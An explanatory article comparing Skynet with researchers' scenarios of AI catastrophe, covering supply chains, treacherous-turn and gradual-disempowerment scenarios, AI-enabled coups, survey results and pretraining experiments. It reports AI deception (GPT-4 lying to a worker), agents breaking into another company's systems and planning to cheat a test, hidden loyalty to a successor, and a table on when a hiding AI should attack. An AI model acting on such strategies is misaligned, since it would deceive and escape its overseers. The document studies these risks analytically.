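| Mining and refining | Haul ore in driverless trucks at some mines, control furnaces | Blast rock, maintain vehicles, run and repair refineries |
| Making silicon wafers | Grow crystals, slice and polish them | Replace worn parts, deal with faults |
| Printing the circuits | Carry wafers between machines, print and etch them | Install, adjust and repair the machines, bring in chemicals |
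| Assembly | Attach chips and memory to boards, test them | Fit cables, cooling and racks |
| Transport | Steer ships and aircraft for much of the journey | Crew them, handle cargo, drive most of the trucks |
| Use | Detect faults, move work to other chips | Replace chips, pumps and power equipment |

An advanced chip spends about three months in the factory and goes through more than 1,000 steps. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print its finest patterns, using parts from thousands of suppliers. Most of the very pure quartz used in crucibles for melting silicon comes from around one small town in North Carolina. To take over chip production, an AI would need all of these places and their suppliers to keep working.

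A robot also needs motors, which usually contain strong magnets made with rare-earth metals. China makes about 90% of those magnets. In April 2025, Elon Musk said that Chinese export controls were affecting production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus.

The finished hardware then needs constant repair. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults, mostly in the hardware, interrupted the training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software restarted the training almost every time without much human help, but it couldn't replace a broken chip.

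### Electricity after a nuclear war

In *Terminator 2*, Skynet provokes a Russian nuclear strike on the country that built it. A real AI that did the same might lose data centres such as Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that Colossus 2's computers can draw about 946 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego's average of about 800. The only AI data centre with a larger capacity is Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts.

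At full power, Colossus 2's computers would use

946 MW × 24 h ≈ 22,700 MWh

of electricity a day, before cooling. A diesel generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours from a litre of fuel, so the site would need about 5.7 million litres a day. That is about 190 large tanker trucks, every day, in a country whose refineries, roads and drivers had just come under nuclear attack.

Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that developers of the largest proposed AI sites intend to build their own off-grid power supplies. A site with gas turbines could keep running through a grid failure, but it would still need gas wells, processing plants and pipelines, and the people who run them. Solar panels need no fuel, but running Colossus 2 on them would take roughly 75 square kilometres of panels and enough batteries to last the night. Smoke from burning cities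 might also block much of the sunlight.

Skynet could survive on much less power. A server with eight leading AI chips can hold a model with a trillion weights and draws about 14 kilowatts, which a farm generator could supply. A few copies in a well-stocked bunker might last for years. But Colossus 2 has enough power for nearly 70,000 such servers. An AI reduced to a handful of them couldn't direct a world war or replace its own broken chips.

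Factories outside the war zone would also struggle to keep running. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and might escape the bombs, but it imports nearly all of its fuel, and its chip factories depend on equipment and materials from the United States, Europe and Japan.

### Getting people to do the work

An AI could avoid many of these problems by getting people to work for it, most easily by paying them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, pays other companies to manufacture them. An AI with enough money and a company to act for it could order chips or robots the same way, and the workers wouldn't need to know that their customer was an AI.

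An AI might also deceive people. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a hired worker to solve a puzzle designed to block automated programs. Ordering a few robots might be almost as easy, but an order large enough for an army would attract attention from banks, suppliers and governments.

Forcing people to work is closer to the films, in which Skynet keeps prisoners to load bodies. It suits simple work that a guard can check by watching. It would work less well in a chip factory, where a skilled prisoner could ruin months of production with a small change that nobody would notice until the chips failed.

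*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note for the think tank Forethought, expects AI-directed human labour to be the first stage in a rapid expansion of industry. It estimates that AI could double the productivity of individual workers, make organisations three times as productive and double the number of manual workers, which together would raise physical output about tenfold. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that an AI would gain far more from employing people than from killing them. Hired workers also need food, banks and something to spend their wages on, so an AI that relied on them would have good reason to avoid a nuclear war.

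### How fast could robots build more robots?

If robots could do all physical work, an AI would no longer need people, and the number of robots could grow quickly. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* describes his method. Binder starts with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others to make its own products. He then treats labour as free and calculates how fast the whole economy could grow by making copies of itself. For a simplified example, suppose $100 worth of factories and robots could make $70 worth of new ones a year, after replacing whatever wore out. If the new ones went straight to work, the doubling time would be

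ln 2 / 0.7 ≈ 1 year

Some estimates put growth much faster. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week and the limits that natural resources would set. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, or about 20 years at Binder's rate and 20 weeks at the faster one.

Both rates depend on robots already being able to do the work. Forethought expects industrial growth to start later than AI growth and to be slower. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as training ends, but manufacturers would need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design.

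A single job that still needed people could also slow the whole buildup. If only human technicians could service the machines that print chips, doubling the number of mines, robots and power stations wouldn't double the supply of chips. Growth would depend on how fast people could train more technicians.

An AI that wanted to replace humanity would therefore do best to wait. Companies and governments have their own reasons to automate mines, factories and armies, and Binder argues that competition would make it hard for any of them to hold back. After enough years, an AI could take over an industrial system that no longer needed human workers. This is the most plausible way for an AI to get a robot army, but unlikely in the near future. The AI would also have to hide its intentions for years while its developer kept training new models to replace it, and those models might not share its goals.

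## What do researchers expect an AI catastrophe to look like?

Researchers expect different kinds of AI catastrophe, most of which don't involve a long war against machines. In some, an AI hides its aims and wins almost at once. In others, people slowly lose influence over their own institutions, or a few people use obedient AI systems to seize power. Some researchers expect no such catastrophe in the foreseeable future.

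### A sudden takeover by one AI

The scenario closest to Skynet comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One AI pulls far ahead of all others, perhaps because it can improve itself. Its goal leaves out human welfare, and because of instrumental convergence, it has reason to gather resources and remove anyone who could stop it. While it is weak, it cooperates, because misbehaviour would get it retrained or switched off. Once it is strong enough to win, it attacks without warning, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

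The treacherous turn makes the theory hard to test. If a safe AI and a patient, dangerous one behave the same way, people can learn little from years of good behaviour about which one they have built. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a philosophy blog, predicted that critics would focus on some of the reasoning in Bostrom's case for doom.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, updated the argument to cover language models in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains their comparison with evolution. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it led them to energy-rich food, but people now satisfy that taste with sucralose, which contains no energy. Training may likewise give an AI preferences that make it behave helpfully during training but very differently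 once it has more power. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if such an AI uses the world's resources for its own ends, people "tend to die as a side effect".

The book illustrates this with a story about an AI named Sable. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Sable releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to the AI for cures. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one possible route, not a prediction. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes for a video version of the story, points out that Sable has abilities the best models lack, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words.

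According to a review in Lawfare, the book's thesis is unproven because three questions remain open: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The last question matters because weaker systems might fail in ways that alert people to the danger.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, describes a fictional American company in September 2027. The company has 300,000 copies of a model named Agent-4, which think about 50 times as fast as people. Agent-4's training rewarded success at tasks much more than honesty, so it treats human rules as annoying constraints. Individual copies don't care about being shut down, since that happens all the time, but the collective tries to preserve itself. It doesn't try to escape, because the company is going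 to let it design its own successor, and it plans to make that successor loyal to Agent-4. Employees find warning signs, but their detectors also give false alarms, so the signs don't prove anything.

In one of the scenario's two endings, the United States continues developing AI because it fears losing to China. An AI named Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons that have already spread undetected through major cities. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that only one side gets superhuman technology. He argues that people with equally advanced tools could detect and block diseases far better than they can now. His objection depends on people having capable AI systems they can trust, but in the scenario the leading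 American and Chinese systems both turn out to be disloyal.

The AI Futures Project has since proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports.

### Failure across a whole society

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, describes two ways AI could go wrong once companies and governments use it almost everywhere. He argues that a catastrophe probably won't look like a single malicious AI surprising its creators.

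In the more violent scenario, "going out with a bang", training accidentally produces systems that seek influence for its own sake. They perform well in training because that is the best way to be given more influence. Testing for trustworthiness may only select for systems that are good at seeming trustworthy. Eventually they run much of the economy, the police and the armed forces. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail. Others stop cooperating because they now stand to gain more from the collapse than from cooperating, and people can't recover.

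Readers disagreed about how much this resembles *Terminator*. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that the essay's wording hid the robot armies. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of this scenario. But he expected people to lose before an army of machines could defeat a united humanity, since "there are easier ways to fail than to win a clean war". For example, military leaders might give an order and find that the machines ignore it.

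Christiano's other scenario, "going out with a whimper", does not require AI systems to turn against people. AI helps people much more with achieving what they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than with achieving what they want, such as fewer crimes. A police force could reduce reports by preventing crime, or by discouraging complaints and hiding its failures. People would correct such problems for a while. But as AI systems became better than people at understanding and running institutions, people would need those same systems to identify the problems.

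Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of the economy, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did nearly all the work, companies would need few workers, and most people would have less to spend. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Political scientists have made a similar argument about governments funded by oil revenue.

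Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes, neither of which requires an attack. In the milder one, people remain well off through investments or state payments but no longer direct the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that no single agent or event causes this kind of failure, so much of the remedy is managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

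People could resist such a slow process for years, while they still had votes, property and control of the police. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies and countries that kept people in charge would fall behind those that didn't, and that businesses would use their growing wealth to influence politics. This is plausible for companies in a competitive market but less convincing for countries, which often accept economic costs to protect farmers, workers or national industries. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they also all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

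### People who use AI against other people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a danger from AI that obeys people who use it to seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, a Soviet coup collapsed after troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Robot soldiers built to obey one person would carry out such an order.

Forethought describes three ways a small group could gain this kind of power. A president could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that put his orders above the law. The head of an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to him and have them pass that loyalty on to each new generation until some of them controlled weapons. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack military robots. Secret loyalty isn't pure speculation,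 because researchers have already trained models that hide a harmful behaviour until a particular signal appears.

All three routes require AI well beyond what existed in 2025, but a coup needs much less machinery than a war on humanity. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army stayed out. The plotters would also still have human workers to run the power stations. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several suppliers and ensuring that no one person commands enough of it to seize power.

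Misuse by terrorists or criminals would require even less. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists, tried and failed to cause mass deaths with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s. It turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Researchers worry that an AI could supply expertise that such a group lacks, though the group would still need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. A disease that killed millions would be a catastrophe, though far short of extinction. Cyberattacks are less likely to kill on that scale because people can usually repair the systems, but a long failure of electricity and water could still cause many deaths.

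The table compares these scenarios with Skynet's six features. "One mind" refers only to unified action, since none of the scenarios requires consciousness.

| Scenario | Rapid general intelligence | Control of all machines | One mind | Turns on people | Nuclear launch authority | Robot armies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single superintelligence | Yes | Eventually | Yes | Yes, after hiding its aims | Not needed | Possible |
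| *AI 2027*, race ending | Yes | Nearly | Yes, as a collective | Yes, after hiding its aims | Not needed | Yes |
| Christiano's "bang" | Advanced, may be slower | Shared among many systems | No | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Christiano's "whimper" | Advanced, may be slower | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Advanced, may be slower | No | No | No | No | No |
| Coup by a small group | Yes | No | No | Only on its leaders' orders | Not needed | Likely |
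| Biological or cyber misuse | No | No | No | Only on its users' orders | No | No |

### Would a real superintelligence be worse than Skynet?

The *Terminator* films show a fairly even fight between people and Skynet. The war begins in 1997, and in 2029 the resistance is winning. skluug points out that Skynet never does anything especially clever, such as inventing a technology that people couldn't match, probably because there would be no film if people had no chance. On this view, the real danger is "worse than Terminator".

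In *Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the films that dodos might have made about the arrival of humans. In these films, the humans would have guns, but some fatal weakness would let the brave dodos win. The real humans had no such weakness. They also compare a superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess program that will beat any human player even though nobody can predict its moves.

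Chess players start with equal pieces, though. If Stockfish started without its queen and both rooks, a good club player could beat it. An AI in a data centre would start with no army or land, and its opponents would control its electricity. The argument therefore assumes that greater intelligence can make up for these disadvantages, or that people will already have given AI control of many military and economic resources. The second assumption seems more likely to hold, since armies and companies have their own reasons to automate.

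The argument also depends on the AI having no serious rival. According to Koçak and colleagues, LeCun expects AI breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and he expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulation the way spam filters block junk mail. Such assistants would help if they were reliable and about as capable as the attacker, but they would fail if most of them shared the same flaw, which is possible when companies train their models in similar ways.

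Finally, the AI must be able to wait. Suppose it has a 20% chance of winning now, and this chance rises by 20 percentage points a year as people automate more. But each year there is some risk that its developer discovers its aims or replaces it. The table shows its overall chance of success, which is the chance that it lasts until it acts multiplied by its chance of winning then.

| Years it waits | Chance of winning if it then attacks | Overall chance, with a 10% yearly risk | Overall chance, with a 30% yearly risk |
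| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 28% |
| 2 | 60% | 49% | 29% |
| 3 | 80% | 58% | 27% |
| 4 | 100% | 66% | 24% |

At a 10% yearly risk, the AI does best to wait until it is certain to win, as the argument predicts. At 30%, its best plan is to attack after two years, when people still have a 40% chance of defeating it. So frequent replacement and close monitoring could produce an earlier and more evenly matched conflict, more like the one in the films. Agent-4 avoids this problem by designing its own replacement, which is one reason to be careful about letting AI systems train their successors.

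A superintelligence that met all these conditions would be worse than Skynet. A less capable system, or one under more pressure, might act too soon and lose, possibly after doing great damage.

### What surveys have found

In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers which scenarios they found most likely, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to divide the probability among six options.

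The two options most like *Terminator* were a hostile superintelligence, with a median of 10%, and Christiano's "bang", with 12%. The other named scenarios had similar medians, with 12.5% for his "whimper" and 10% each for war and deliberate misuse. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%. skluug had claimed that Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views fairly represented the field, but withdrew the claim when someone pointed out these results.

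The similar medians hide strong disagreement. Every scenario had at least one supporter who gave it 70% or more, while 89% of the researchers gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Also, 69% had become less convinced of the superintelligence scenario since they entered the field. But concern about misaligned AI in general was still high. When each person's probabilities for the superintelligence and both of Christiano's scenarios were added together, the median was 50%. (This is more than the sum of the three separate medians, because people favoured different scenarios.)

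These percentages assume that a catastrophe happens. Someone who put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, and gave a hostile superintelligence a 10% share of that risk, would give that scenario a 1% chance overall. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* also notes that the survey covered people who were already worried enough about AI to make it their career. The survey's options overlapped, and it took place before most people had used a language model, so it's now mainly of historical interest.

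In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a much broader group of 2,778 published AI researchers. About 86% thought that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Respondents rated their concern about individual scenarios but didn't divide the probability of a catastrophe among them, so we can't tell from the results whether opinion has changed since 2020.

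Severin Field's smaller survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, suggests that many haven't studied the arguments behind these scenarios. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that none of this is close. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades and stayed under human control. A new AI method first has to become a useful product, and organisations then have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes can do serious harm to be especially slow to rely on AI.

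They also distinguish an AI's abilities from its power. A highly capable system with few permissions can do little harm, and people can add monitoring and automatic cut-offs. Before anyone trusted an AI with important decisions, it would have to perform well on less important ones, where dangerous behavior should show up. They would rather make society more resilient to accidents and attacks than restrict AI to a few companies, because restriction would leave fewer people able to find problems.

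Kokotajlo and his colleagues agree that factories and regulations slow things down, but they don't think these will slow AI research very much. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains their argument that smarter researchers, including AI ones, can get more out of the same chips. It reports that about half of AI's progress since 2020 came from better methods. An AI company can also adopt its own models immediately, without waiting for hospitals or courts.

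The Hugging Face attack gives each side some support. The agents did their damage during a test, before any customer had used the internal model that ran most of them, so slow adoption gave no protection. They also escaped the kind of limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. But people stopped them within days, and the company recovered, as one would expect if ordinary security can contain such failures.

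In a joint article in November 2025, the two camps agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger general AI arrived, and that this stronger AI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that nobody has solved the problem of giving AI the right goals, and that AI shouldn't control critical systems. They mainly disagree about how soon the stronger AI will come.

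The computer scientist Cal Newport regards superintelligence as a fantasy but still calls for government intervention. In *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he blames recent dangers on reckless experiments by companies trying to build superintelligence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes a position between these views on loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it without major sacrifices, if at all. The report concludes that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities to cause this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision, and that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. The report came out in February, five months before the Hugging Face attack, but even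 in that attack the agents could not stop people from shutting them out.

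## Does the comparison with Skynet help people think about AI?

The comparison with Skynet quickly conveys why a very capable AI might be dangerous, but it is a poor guide to which dangers are close. People have used it both to warn of AI risks and to dismiss them. Researchers know little about how much the films affect public opinion. They have better evidence that training language models on text about badly behaved AI can change how the models behave.

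### Arguing from a film

Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that when he brought up advanced AI, people usually mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He called this generalising from fictional evidence. He thought people treated these stories like past cases to learn from, even though they knew the stories were invented. Screenwriters choose events that make a good story. Bostrom has asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning. There are hardly any, so a person who learned about the future from films would expect humanity to have a chance to fight back, whatever the real odds.

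Yudkowsky also doubted that people can simply correct for a film's mistakes. In experiments on anchoring, people who start from an arbitrary number and adjust it usually stop too close to where they started. Someone who starts with Skynet and takes away the time travel and the red eyes may end up with something too much like Skynet, and never consider a slow shift to an economy that can run without people.

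A film also gives critics an easy target. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) complained that critics often attacked film plots instead of researchers' arguments, and sometimes attributed those plots to researchers who had explicitly rejected them. Eden misread Skynet as malevolent, but his complaint about the debate still holds.

### "The Skynet thing"

Stuart Russell ran into this problem with the US Defense Department after warning that autonomous weapons could become a cheap means of mass killing. He told Crowder (2017) that a very senior official had assured him, "with a straight face", that the department's experts saw no risk of such weapons taking over the world like Skynet. Russell hadn't claimed that there was such a risk. In January 2018 he and three colleagues wrote that the "Skynet thing" had no connection with the risk of people using these weapons for mass killing.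 They argued that nobody could expect the public to understand this if the officials in charge did not.

Russell responded with another film, the short *Slaughterbots*, which he and the Future of Life Institute released in November 2017. In it, the head of a fictional company shows an audience a palm-sized drone with face recognition and a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. The danger in the film is "robots that obey the wrong human", as Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019) puts it, rather than robots that rebel.

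The film's argument depends on the attack being large. An attacker who wanted only a few dozen drones might as well use pilots, but if each drone needs a pilot, an attack with 10,000 drones needs 10,000 pilots. Software removes that limit, and Russell compared this to Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees. He also told Crowder that such a weapon would need to work only half the time.

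*Slaughterbots* is also fiction, and experts disagreed about how realistic it was. Paul Scharre replied that armies were already developing ways to jam or shoot down small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Russell knew of no defence that would work against a very large swarm. The war in Ukraine gives each of them some support, since both armies hang nets over roads to catch drones, but drones still carry out most strikes. Russell and Scharre were still debating the weapon itself, which the official who answered about Skynet never discussed.

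Calling a system Skynet can also draw attention away from the people responsible for it. Kellman and Bahr quote a Reddit user who, on learning about Israel's target-marking system Lavender, wrote that Skynet had arrived under "a pleasant name". But Israeli officers chose to use Lavender and approved its targets, so changing how it is used would mean changing the officers' orders.

### The case for the comparison

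skluug argues that the films get the two most important points right: people may build an AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. When people ask whether AI risk is like *Terminator*, they aren't asking about time travel. If an expert says no and then describes machines killing everyone, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the expert is hiding something. skluug suspects that many experts deny the likeness mainly because the film sounds silly, and considers that dishonest.

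Avoiding the comparison can also cause mistakes. In a 2019 article for Vox, Dylan Matthews argued that an AI disaster would be creepier than *Terminator*, and used Paul Christiano's two scenarios as examples. In the more violent one, AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example. The article therefore left out the part of the scenario that most resembles *Terminator*. Christiano wasn't sure whether the misreading had led to the article's angle or the other way round.

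Films have sometimes helped build support for preventing a disaster. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom skluug quotes, thinks *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, both from 1998, helped asteroid research win political backing. But people had also seen a comet hit Jupiter four years earlier, and astronomers wanted money for a specific task, finding and tracking the large asteroids. AI researchers don't agree on a comparable plan, and Ord isn't optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

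The comparison works better when it supports a specific proposal. Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?* uses the film to argue for laws that would keep people involved in nuclear decisions. That proposal closely fits the plot of *Terminator 2*.

### What generals and Cameron mean by it

American military leaders have used the word "Terminator" for weapons that nobody expects to rebel. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum". According to Kellman and Bahr, the problem was that machines might be able to decide whom to kill, and kill them, before people had agreed on rules for such machines.

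Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that make worse decisions but make them faster. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez discusses his question in an interview with Scharre, who fears that this competitive pressure could lead to "flash wars", in which automated forces escalate a conflict as quickly as trading programs crash a market, and nobody can stop the fighting.

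Selva and Work were asking what to do about weapons that people would build and deploy. They used "Terminator" as a vivid name for an autonomous weapon, and their question didn't depend on a system like Skynet. But an audience can easily hear the word as a prediction of a robot uprising and reject it for that reason.

Cameron's own warnings have also been mainly about weapons. In a 2023 television interview, he called the weaponisation of AI the biggest danger and said of a conflict involving AI weapons, "You have no ability to de-escalate." In a 2024 video, he called the Skynet problem "an actual thing". In August 2025, he told *Rolling Stone* that a "Terminator-style apocalypse" was still possible if countries combined AI with weapons, including nuclear ones, because people would have so little time to make decisions. He is worried about speed and delegation, which are among the more realistic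 parts of the 1991 story.

Making the films doesn't make Cameron a forecaster. Kellman and Bahr doubt that he meant the first film as a warning, and repeat the well-known story that the idea came to him in a fever dream. He also isn't against AI in general, since he joined the board of Stability AI, which makes image-generating models, in 2024.

### "Skynet Day"

In an article distributed by the Associated Press, Kellman and Bahr describe "Skynet Day" as shorthand for 22 July 2026. Hugging Face had shut out OpenAI's agents nine days earlier, so the name refers to the day the news alarmed people, not the attack itself. They write that the 1984 film now looks like a forecast of the incident, but that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told his staff to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety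 incident".

Hundreds of agents broke into another company's computers without being told to, which is a little like Skynet in *Terminator 3*. But they were trying to pass a test, and they had no single commander and no weapons.

"Skynet Day" got people's attention, but it leads them to the wrong questions, such as whether the agents had become self-aware or turned against humanity. Engineers who want to prevent another attack need to ask why supposedly isolated agents could leave each other messages, why working credentials were exposed on the internet, and why nobody stopped the agents while they spent days planning how to cheat.

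### What the public and researchers worry about

It's hard to measure how films affect beliefs about AI, because people who choose to watch *Terminator* may already differ from those who don't. A 2019 survey of 1,078 people in Britain by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal found that 25% thought AI meant robots. Films may be partly responsible, but the survey couldn't show that.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closer to a direct test with a survey experiment published in 2018. People who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. But when the researchers reminded people of popular culture before asking for their views, this link disappeared, especially among the keenest science-fiction viewers. Young and Carpenter suggest that the reminder made people think of friendly armed robots too. Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator, for example,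 is a hero in the second film. So mentioning the films doesn't necessarily make people more afraid of the weapons.

Another worry is that frightening stories distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the distraction theory for individual readers. However, the experiments used headlines rather than films, and they can't show what happens in a newspaper or a parliament, where time spent on one risk isn't available for another.

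Researchers and the public differ more in their hopes for AI than in their fears. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers around the world with a 2023 survey of the British public.

| View | AI researchers | British public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
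| AI will not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

When asked to choose harms from a list, both the public and the researchers most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked the researchers what worried them most about AI. About 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% the effect on jobs. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than the 5% who named public misunderstanding of AI. One respondent feared how people would use much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit, rather than a "SkyNet-like scenario".

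Researchers outside the 3% may still think a catastrophe is possible. Someone could worry more about misuse, which is already happening, and still see a real chance of extinction, as the median researcher in Katja Grace's survey did. O'Donovan and colleagues think Grace's survey hid researchers' uncertainty by asking them for probabilities. Their own survey had a response rate of only 7.6% and took place two years before the Hugging Face attack, which may have changed some minds.

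### Training models on text about hostile AI

Skynet might also affect AI directly, because language models learn from text that includes film scripts, reviews and arguments about killer robots. If a model that has only learned to predict text is told that it is an AI assistant, it will continue in whatever way its training text suggests an AI would. In March 2025 Alex Turner, who had also worked on the mathematics of power-seeking, warned of "self-fulfilling misalignment", in which a model may learn to lie and resist control if most of the AI systems in its training text do.

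Anthropic published an early test of the idea that year. Its researchers trained models on invented documents that claimed Claude tends to cheat on its tasks but gave no examples of it doing so. The models became more likely to cheat, though further training removed the worst of the cheating.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a model from scratch, varying only the text about AI. Each version had 6.9 billion weights and learned from about 550 billion tokens of text. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including fictional characters such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from ordinary text plus a small share (about 1%) of invented documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

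The researchers then gave each model 4,174 situations and two possible actions in each, one of them harmful or disloyal. In one situation, taken from Agent-4's story in *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and has to choose whether to make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The invented documents covered 2,671 of the situations, and the researchers left out the other 1,503 to test whether any effect carried over to them. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action.

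| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so the first version did only slightly better than chance. Removing text about AI made a clear difference, but the filter removed news and safety research as well as fiction, so this result doesn't show how much of the harm came from stories like *Terminator*. Adding more documents about bad AI raised the rate of bad choices by only six percentage points, and only in the situations those documents described.

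Tice and colleagues then trained all four versions further to act as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The version trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has been exposed to more of it. But the bad effect lasted when they added documents about badly behaved AI only near the end of the initial training.

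Stories about good AI helped much less than documents that described an AI's choices in dangerous situations. In one test, the researchers used 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. Most of a novel is about other characters and events, and examples of good companionship may teach a small model little about whether to deceive its developers. The more successful documents also resembled the test questions, which may account for much of their advantage.

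These models are far smaller than the leading ones and can't work as agents, so the experiment measured only which of two answers they chose. Tice and colleagues had the resources to train each version only once, and didn't use the more intensive later training that leading companies do. Nobody knows how large the effect would be in a model like Astra.

Even so, the results give developers little reason to remove Skynet from their training text. The most helpful documents often described an AI that considered doing something harmful and decided against it, and the models trained on them did much better than the model trained on almost no text about AI.
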